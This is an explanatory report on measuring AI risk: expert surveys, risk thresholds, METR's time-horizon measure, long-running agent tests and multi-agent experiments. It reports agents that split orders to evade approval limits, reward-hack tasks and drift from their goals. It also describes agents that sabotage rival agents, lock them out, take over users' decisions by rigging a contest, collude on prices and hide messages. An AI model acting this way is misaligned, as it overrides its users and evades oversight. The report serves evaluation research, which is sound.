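Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers removed answers from two of the seven who had misread a question. They published estimates that models from early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

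The experts worked in two groups, and their individual answers differed more than the published range suggests. For the hardest puzzle, three members of one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two remaining members of the other both gave 38%. None of these five estimates falls inside the published range. The first group thought that a model this good at puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that puzzles are too tidy to reveal much about real malware work. Discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the fourth puzzle, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues whose first estimates were 55% and 60%.

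Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real event, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Adding more puzzles would not resolve a disagreement about what puzzles measure.

SaferAI then built nine complete cyber risk models, from amateur phishing to state espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates four things in each: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. A single model, with ten inputs and five levels of AI capability, required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, so the panel covered only one model, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight, the researchers prompted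 Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected yearly loss. The reliability of this result depends largely on the simulated experts, whose estimates can be compared with those of human experts for the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After these differences were multiplied through the chain, the two panels' implied increases in total risk differed in places by more than a factor of ten.

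The two models in which AI appeared to reduce risk deserve particular suspicion. The reduction arose partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline without AI. Cutting off the high values lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. This is the reverse of the effect in the purchasing example.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They are more useful for finding where experts disagree, and events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, the discrepancy needs explaining. A forecast of "significantly" higher losses would be much harder to refute.

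The link between benchmark scores and risk also needs to be updated often. Model scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to about 60% within 2025, and a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they can all solve it.

### A survey that ranks AI risks

Elicitation can also compare whole categories of risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise after seeing the group's answers and reasons. The experts rated severity from 1 to 5 and gave the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and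 cost-effective countermeasures. These were the five most severe risks:

| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe, current practice (95% interval) | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
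| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Below 10% |

The severity scores are so close that the order within the table means little. The order also depends on what people do about the risks. With countermeasures, competition is no longer above 10%, while environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) are.

The percentages average the experts' beliefs and depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. A loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different routes to the threshold in mind. Forecasting tournaments gave figures of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but for a far stricter threshold of about 800 million deaths. A research funder could reasonably use the survey to choose topics, but the manufacturer cannot use it to choose between the risks of a burst hose and a wrong payment.

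### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Aviation and nuclear regulators express risk limits as probabilities of harm. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, the general rule in safety engineering is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

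The software company could set its own limit, such as an average loss of €200,000 a year. Whether it meets the limit depends on which estimate it uses. The best guess of €100,000 is under the limit, but the average over all the uncertainty, €340,000, is over it. After a test with 20 wrong payments, that average falls below the limit, to €135,000. A limit therefore gives the company a reason to find out more. It also requires a usable estimate, and for most frontier risks the evidence for one is not as good as the records behind the aviation rule.

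Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A threshold is a level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards or stops a release. Thresholds are practical because developers can test for them before anyone has been harmed. But a capability score does not measure risk, so it cannot show how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is enough. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice requires to allow for errors in testing. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often do not make clear whether their thresholds apply to the model alone or to an expert attacker using it.

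Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses thresholds to sort models into green, yellow and red zones, and a model in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its risks are under control. The laboratory tested 18 models from that period in seven areas and placed none in red. It also ran experiments on collusion between agents but assigned no zone for it, because a model's capability does not by itself determine how large that risk is.

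A growing number of developers also consider marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with some baseline. This measure suits dangers that already exist without the model. Criminals were stealing money online long before language models, for example, so a developer deciding on a release wants to know how much the release would add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk in such cases but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

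The choice of baseline can determine how large a risk appears. Developers have compared their models with unaided people, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify deployment by comparing its model with competitors' models.

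The main objection is that a moving baseline hides the growth in total risk. If each release is allowed to add 5% to the risk left by the previous one, ten releases can add 63%, even though each one passes. The sales agents raised prices in the same way, by 2% at a time. Competition makes the problem worse because each company can use the others' models as its baseline, while its own model becomes part of theirs.

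Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, is a reasonable basis for deciding on a single release. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one protects hardly anyone and denies people its benefits. But judging each release this way leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. A fixed baseline, such as the level of harm before language models, would show the total, and SaferAI's cyber models use a baseline of this kind. Someone would still have to enforce a limit on the total. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, and airlines cannot raise it by citing the risks other airlines take.

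### Harms that rank badly

In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the severity scale misses something they care about. The second explanation is plausible for any harm that builds up slowly. If the manufacturer's buyers gradually forget how to negotiate, the harm has no specific date and no obvious severity score.

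Risk models have the same difficulty, because they need a triggering event that can be counted. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. Trees are also poorly suited to loops, such as when each price the agent pays becomes the reference for the next. That loop would cost a single manufacturer about €56,000 in its first year. The expected loss from wrong payments is €100,000 across 200 customers, or €500 each, so price drift would be the larger risk even if its probability were only 1%.

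Multiplying a baseline frequency cannot give a useful estimate for a type of attack that has never happened, because the baseline is zero. Past cases also influence which scenarios analysts model. Capability thresholds do not help with a danger that nobody has identified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers on their commitments to look for unknown risks. Nine received 0%, and the other three received at most 10%.

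Robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk, avoids the need for a single probability. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures, judge the results by several measures, and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. A real analysis might use thousands of futures. Two are enough to show the idea for one manufacturer, with yearly costs that include the control itself:

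| Option | Prices stay honest | Prices drift upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent as it is | €0 | €56,000 |
| Compare prices with the market every month | €6,000 | €11,000 |
| Have a human approve every order | €50,000 | €50,000 |

Leaving the agent alone has the lowest expected cost if the chance of drift is below about 12%, but nobody knows that chance. The monthly comparison is never more than €6,000 worse than the best choice in hindsight, while each of the other options could be more than €40,000 worse. The manager can therefore choose the monthly comparison without knowing the chance of drift.

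The manager can also consider measures that have no price. If the manager wants buyers to be able to take over when the agent is off, human approval looks better than its cost suggests. A mixture might do well on both cost and buyers' readiness, with monthly comparisons for most suppliers and buyers handling a few suppliers themselves.

The method can lead analysts to favour expensive precautions if they include barely credible futures, and it cannot test an option against a future nobody has imagined. Ziosi and colleagues consider its suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

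## Testing one agent over hours or days

Suppose the software company ranks split orders, like the three for pump parts that each stayed under the approval limit, near the top of its list. It wants to know whether the agent still follows the rule against splitting orders in its fourth week, when a machine is idle and approval is slow. Asking the model whether it may split an order would show only that it knows the rule, so the company has to run the agent for four weeks or in a convincing simulation of four weeks.

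### Building the test

If the company tested the agent in a customer's real purchasing system, a failure would cost real money and nobody could repeat the run with one thing changed. So it builds a copy with an invented catalogue, forty simulated suppliers, an order ledger, and a clock that jumps to the next working day once the agent has finished. Four simulated weeks then take a few hours. The copy is less realistic because a programmer has to invent every supplier, and simulated suppliers may always reply politely within a minute, unlike real ones. Records of real use can make a test more realistic. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. Its test environment contains emails, receipts, out-of-date information and phishing attempts.

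Each run needs a limit on time and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that its user pays for. Without a limit, an agent that gets stuck could run forever. If the limit is too low, the agent will look less capable than it is, and a dangerous agent may look safe. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers the best-known test from the Californian non-profit METR, describes how staff check after the runs whether the model had enough tokens, a useful precaution. The software company could also double the budget for a few runs. If the results change, the original budget was too small.

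The company must also decide how to manage the agent's memory. A model can read only so much text at once, so in a long run the scaffold has to drop, summarise or file away older material. The test should use the same memory setup that customers will have, because a rule can disappear when the scaffold condenses three weeks of history into a page. To check for this, the company can repeat the test with the rule restated every morning. If the split orders stop, the rule had probably been lost in the first test, whereas if they continue, the agent is breaking a rule that is still in its context.

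Next comes the temptation. In the fourth week a pump breaks down, the parts cost €12,000, and the human buyer is away until Thursday. The agent can wait, look for someone else with authority, or split the order. The company should plant the same breakdown in the first week of other runs, and should also have runs with no breakdown at all. Otherwise it cannot separate the effect of the long run from the effect of the pressure. Invented results for 25 runs of each kind might look like this:

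| Runs with a split order | No breakdown | Pump breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Fourth week | 1 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

Here neither a long run nor pressure has much effect alone, and a short test that included the pressure would have missed most of the problem. Conflicting instructions work the same way. For example, the manager says to use only approved suppliers, and two weeks later the workshop foreman asks for one who is not on the list. The company has to write down beforehand which responses it would accept as correct, or it will be tempted to decide after seeing what the agent did.

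Finally, someone has to score the run. A score for the outcome alone would record that the pump is working and the month's spending is within the limit, whether or not the agent split the order. A score for the trajectory also records each violation, when it happened and whether the agent reported it. UA.News reports that about 10% of the ShellBench attempts with a generally correct result still failed at least one safety criterion.

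Outcome scores also lose information when the agent fails. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, addresses this in its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an agent attempts a long attack. The institute divides the attack into ordered steps and counts how many the agent completes. A pass-or-fail score would treat an agent that stops at step 3 of a twenty-step attack the same as one that stops at step 17. By counting steps, the institute also found that newer models get further on the same token budget, and that the same model gets further on a larger one. The count is only a rough scale, since one step may be far harder than the five before it. The ranges also had no active defenders, so progress through them overstates what an agent could do against a well-guarded network.

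### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure from long tests. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which reduces the effect of one slow person. For example, times of 2, 4 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 4 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 4 hours 40 minutes.

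An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives a task length of *h* × (1/4)^(1/b). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, can serve as an example. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives roughly 16 hours for the longest tasks it managed, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If 16 hours is the 50% horizon, *b* is about 1.

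The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. A 99% horizon would be useful to anyone deciding whether to let an agent handle money, but this estimate is too unreliable to use. One of the method's main developers at METR explains that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length. Even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon. Both come from the same two-parameter curve, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure.

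A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. This consistency is useful to a company choosing work to delegate if it can find out which tasks fall into each group.

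The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. The measure is therefore of limited use in the purchasing agent's case. Buying a box of bearings might take a person twenty minutes, well within the range of current models. The upward drift in prices takes a year of such purchases to develop, and no time horizon would reveal it.

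The time horizon measures capability, not harm. A longer one means an agent could complete a longer harmful project if it tried to or somebody asked it to, and that people will probably trust it with longer jobs. It doesn't show whether the agent would split an order.

### A suite that ran short of long tasks

Testers need tasks that an agent fails in order to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. It had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

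Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

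The suite may have understated what agents could do. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, points out that agents had by then written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a naive reading of the measured horizons would have suggested. These jobs were, however, much better specified than most work.

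The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons and leaves their ratios unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, which would also distort the trend. This possible bias remains untested.

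The choice of tasks matters more. When METR changed its suite, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, with tasks that are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

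The results on judgement are weaker. In one task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably somewhat lower than what METR's staff would choose to use. Models are improving at judgement too, but nobody yet has a trend line for it.

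One reason for the gap is that the tasks that are easiest to put in a test are also the easiest to train on. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check success. Benchmarks favour the same kind of task. The METR author who set out the method's limits concedes that a gradable test that did not overstate the models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training environments, which is hard to achieve.

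### How much the tasks resemble work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the fullest case against the original 2025 suite. Much of it starts from differences between the tasks and real work that METR had already listed. The tasks could be scored automatically, involved no other agents, seldom required the agent to conserve a limited resource, seldom penalized a single mistake, and took place in environments that only the agent changed. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

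Witkin's objections to the human times are weaker. Witkin objects that METR had only about three human times per task, mostly from people in its own professional network, and that it paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. But METR also paid bonuses for speed, and the reanalysis suggests that errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. Contamination is a more serious concern. Eleven of the 35 task families that Witkin could trace had public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training.

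The objection about realism has since gained support from records of actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own inside the company. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

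OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks, which seems to conflict with a chart showing a time horizon of one week. Part of the difference comes from who is timed. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task on METR's scale could then take an OpenAI researcher four hours, in which case the two sources nearly agree at the 50% success level.

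Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Impossible tasks make high success rates much harder to reach. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A large gap remained after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this.

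A smaller comparison points the same way. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

METR's chart is therefore fairly good evidence of how fast agents are improving, but a poor guide to how long a job a particular firm can hand over. The manufacturer should discount it more than most firms should, because its agent's job includes nearly everything METR left out of its original tasks. The agent bargains with other agents, works to a budget, faces changing prices and can lose €50,000 through one wrong payment.

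### Whether behaviour lasts

Another kind of long test measures whether an agent can keep doing a job properly when each step is easy. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a daily fee, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Results varied widely between runs of the same model, and even the strongest models had runs that failed. An agent might assume that an order had arrived when it had not, lose track of what it had bought, or abandon the business over an imagined crisis and never return to it.

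Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up. It seems that a mistaken belief in the model's history can be enough to cause a breakdown. If so, a larger memory will not by itself prevent such failures in the purchasing agent, and the company should look for the first false entry in the agent's notes as well as the first bad order.

As a safety test, Vending-Bench has an obvious limitation. Its score is money, so an agent that lies to a supplier and gets a discount does better than an honest one. This is less of a defect than it sounds, because the temptation comes free with the simulation, but somebody has to read the emails. (A later version, Vending-Bench Arena, sets several agents to compete.)

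An agent can also stay coherent while its goal gradually changes, which researchers call goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested this with a simulated stock trader. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, and it then faced pressure towards a competing one. The study counted both what the agent did for the wrong goal and what it failed to undo, such as keeping shares it had bought for a purpose that no longer applied. An assessor who looked only for forbidden actions would miss the second kind of drift.

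All the models drifted to some degree, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal over a very long run. Drift grew as the history lengthened, which Arike and colleagues link to models' tendency to continue the patterns in their own past actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same trading simulation with newer models and found most of them much steadier. But many of them drifted when they took over a run in which a weaker model had already drifted. This matters for the software company because it will eventually replace the model inside the purchasing agent and leave the old file of notes in place. A test that starts every new model with an empty file would not cover this case.

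Forgetting is hard to demonstrate because an agent can fail to follow an instruction for other reasons. In one ShellBench task, according to UA.News, agents failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. They may have forgotten the pick-up, never noticed it among the other messages, or noticed it without seeing that it mattered. Evaluators can separate these possibilities by asking a copy of the agent, at the point of failure, what constraints apply. If the copy lists the pick-up, the agent still had the information but did not use it. A reminder helps an agent that has lost the instruction, but an agent that has it and ignores it needs a control outside the model, such as ordering software that refuses split orders.

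### How long tests go wrong

Long tests have many parts, and any of them can break. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that an agent could get the marks without doing the work. The changes affected about a third of a carefully built suite that much of the industry was already quoting. In the purchasing test, suppose a fault in the simulator loses every request for approval, and the agent splits the order after waiting three simulated days for a reply. The company would wrongly record the agent as dishonest because of the simulator's fault. Having a person work through the simulation first would probably catch the fault.

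A change of scaffold can reverse a ranking. UA.News reports that on ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in one scaffold and worse in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the first and 38.1% in the second. The company's test therefore covers only its current product, not the model in general or next year's version of the scaffold.

Graders are another weak point. A grader that reads each step separately will pass all three orders for pump parts, and one that reads only the final report will see only that the pump is running. The company needs a check that adds up related orders across days and rarely raises false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of steps will produce ten false alarms in a run of 1,000 steps and 500 in fifty such runs, and the people reading them will start to skim. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspect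 runs, and then has several people review them. This is one reason a round of about 1,000 runs takes at least one to two weeks.

Tests often give agents smaller budgets than users do. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Some of that presumably paid for many agents running at once. Even so, a test that stops each run at $100 covers only the beginning of what such users do and will miss any failures that come late.

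But long runs are expensive. If each step of the purchasing agent reads 20,000 tokens, a 1,000-step run reads 20 million, which costs €100 at €5 per million tokens. The 50 four-week runs in the table therefore cost €5,000, and doing them for each combination of two models and three scaffolds costs €30,000. Human comparisons cost even more. Lee calculates that METR, which pays at least $50 an hour, would spend at least $8,000 to time one person on one 160-hour task, and doubts that many good programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it.

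The company can save money by running the agent through three weeks once, saving the state, and starting 25 copies from there. That takes 7,000 steps instead of 25,000. But the copies share one past, so an odd habit the agent picked up in its second week would appear in all of them and look like a general tendency. Five different histories with five copies each would take 10,000 steps, still less than half the original number, and would give the company some chance of noticing that the habit isn't general.

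## Testing agents that work or compete with one another

The four-week test of the purchasing agent used simulated suppliers. Scripted suppliers cannot learn from the agent's choices, copy one another's prices or agree on a minimum price, but real sales agents might do all three. To find out whether they do, the software company has to test several live agents together.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

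*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate. Conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

Conflict in this sense covers any outcome, hostile or not, that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another. Suppose a supplier would sell a bearing for €80 and a manufacturer would pay €100, but their agents bargain until the offer lapses. That counts as conflict even if both agents were polite and loyal to their owners.

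Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works if everyone follows it, so testing either model only with models trained on the same rules could miss the problem.

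The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can cause another. A message channel would help the two drivers, but it would also help twelve sales agents fix a price. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models improve. Conflict and collusion, however, could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's interests.

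### Choosing the agents and the baseline

The software company wants to know whether the dozen sales agents would raise the price the purchasing agent pays. It must decide how many agents to run, which models to use, what goal to give each one and how they can communicate.

The number matters because groups can behave differently as they grow. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository. The larger the swarm, the smaller the share of proposed changes that reached the common code. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them, because the changes often clashed and the agents gave up on them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer clashes, but only because each agent kept almost entirely to its own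 files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared files and still completed most of its changes. A tester who counted only completed changes would have missed the difference between working together and staying apart. (The games were bad in every case.)

Copies of one model are cheap and convenient to use, but they tend to make the same choices. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all tried to get their jobs accepted by sending constant requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

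This similarity makes it more likely that all the agents fail together. Suppose each sales agent has a 5% chance of misreading a new order form. If the errors are independent, there is practically no chance that all twelve agents misread it, but if the agents are copies that read it the same way, the chance is 5%. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different developers. A tester can mix models to allow for this, but with three models to choose from, there are 91 ways to make up the twelve sales agents, even if it doesn't matter which supplier uses which model, so the company will have to test a sample.

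Agents' goals and communication channels need the same care. An agent told to maximise this week's profit may behave differently from one told to keep customers for years. Agents that can't exchange private messages could still collude tacitly through published prices, and they might also hide messages inside ordinary text (steganography).

Tests with many agents can't show a group effect without a baseline. In an invented example, a carton costs €100 at competitive prices, and a company's purchasing agent pays €115 when twelve live sales agents can message one another. The company repeats the test with one live sales agent and eleven scripted sellers that keep to competitive prices, and the purchasing agent pays €104. With twelve live agents and no messages, it pays €109. So €4 of the increase doesn't come from the sales agents' effect on one another, €5 appears when they can react to one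 another's prices, and €6 appears when they can also exchange messages. A test with one sales agent and no other sellers would be the wrong baseline, because a lone seller is a monopolist.

For agents that work as a team, the usual baselines are one agent with all the information, or the same number of agents working separately with the same total token budget. If the team has a larger budget than the baseline, the benefit of using more tokens can look like the benefit of teamwork. The company should also count each group as one result, since the agents in a group influence one another. A hundred runs with four agents each provide 100 independent results, not 400.

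### Groups that fail to pool what they know

One of Anthropic's experiments shows what a good single-agent baseline can establish. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew favoured one option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and human groups often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

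Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, while groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%. For comparison, four voters tossing coins would give it at least three votes 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every episode, so the models could reason well enough. The groups failed because agents did not share the decisive facts, or did not change their minds when they heard them.

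A second experiment suggests that such agents should not simply trust one another more. One agent made a series of decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could detect this only by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Since an agent will do badly in this experiment if it trusts everyone and in the hidden-profile task if it trusts nobody, a developer who trains for one of these tests should also run the other.

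The scripted scouts are also useful because they behave identically in every run, so the tester can change the rate of lying and nothing else. But unlike a dishonest supplier, they cannot adapt when the agent stops believing them.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. The software ran on a shared machine, and at first none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

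All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. They stopped one another's programs, removed one another's access and disguised their own software. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
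- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

The 98% is encouraging, but it describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. If the machine had been handling a company's orders, customers could have lost service in the meantime. A safety score should therefore also record whether any agent used force, how long the disruption lasted and what the agents failed to repair.

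A truce can also be a poor outcome for the people who gave the instructions. In many of the successful episodes the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide, which is probably what their users would want. But in several episodes the Mythos 5 agents made that decision, which belonged to their users, by holding a contest to see which language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions.

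The experiment used copies of one model with administrator rights, so the percentages may not hold for groups of different models or for agents with fewer permissions. A useful control would replace the rival agents with a faulty script that keeps undoing the agent's work. If the agent sabotaged the script as readily as it sabotaged rivals, the problem would be how it handles obstacles in general rather than how it treats other agents.

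### Sellers that keep prices high

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

Identical prices are weaker evidence of collusion than they seem. Sellers with equal costs also match prices when they compete hard, because each has to follow the lowest price, and copies of one model may pick the same price without colluding. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know how far the price is above the competitive level.

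In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 periods, and left notes for itself. It had no information about how demand worked or whether its rival was an AI, and the two agents could not exchange messages. If each product costs 1 to supply, the demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92.

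Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that it should do nothing to undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets. They averaged about 1.69 with the second set and were higher with the first, where total profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first set still answered correctly, when asked, that lower prices lead to more sales, so the difference did not come from missing information.

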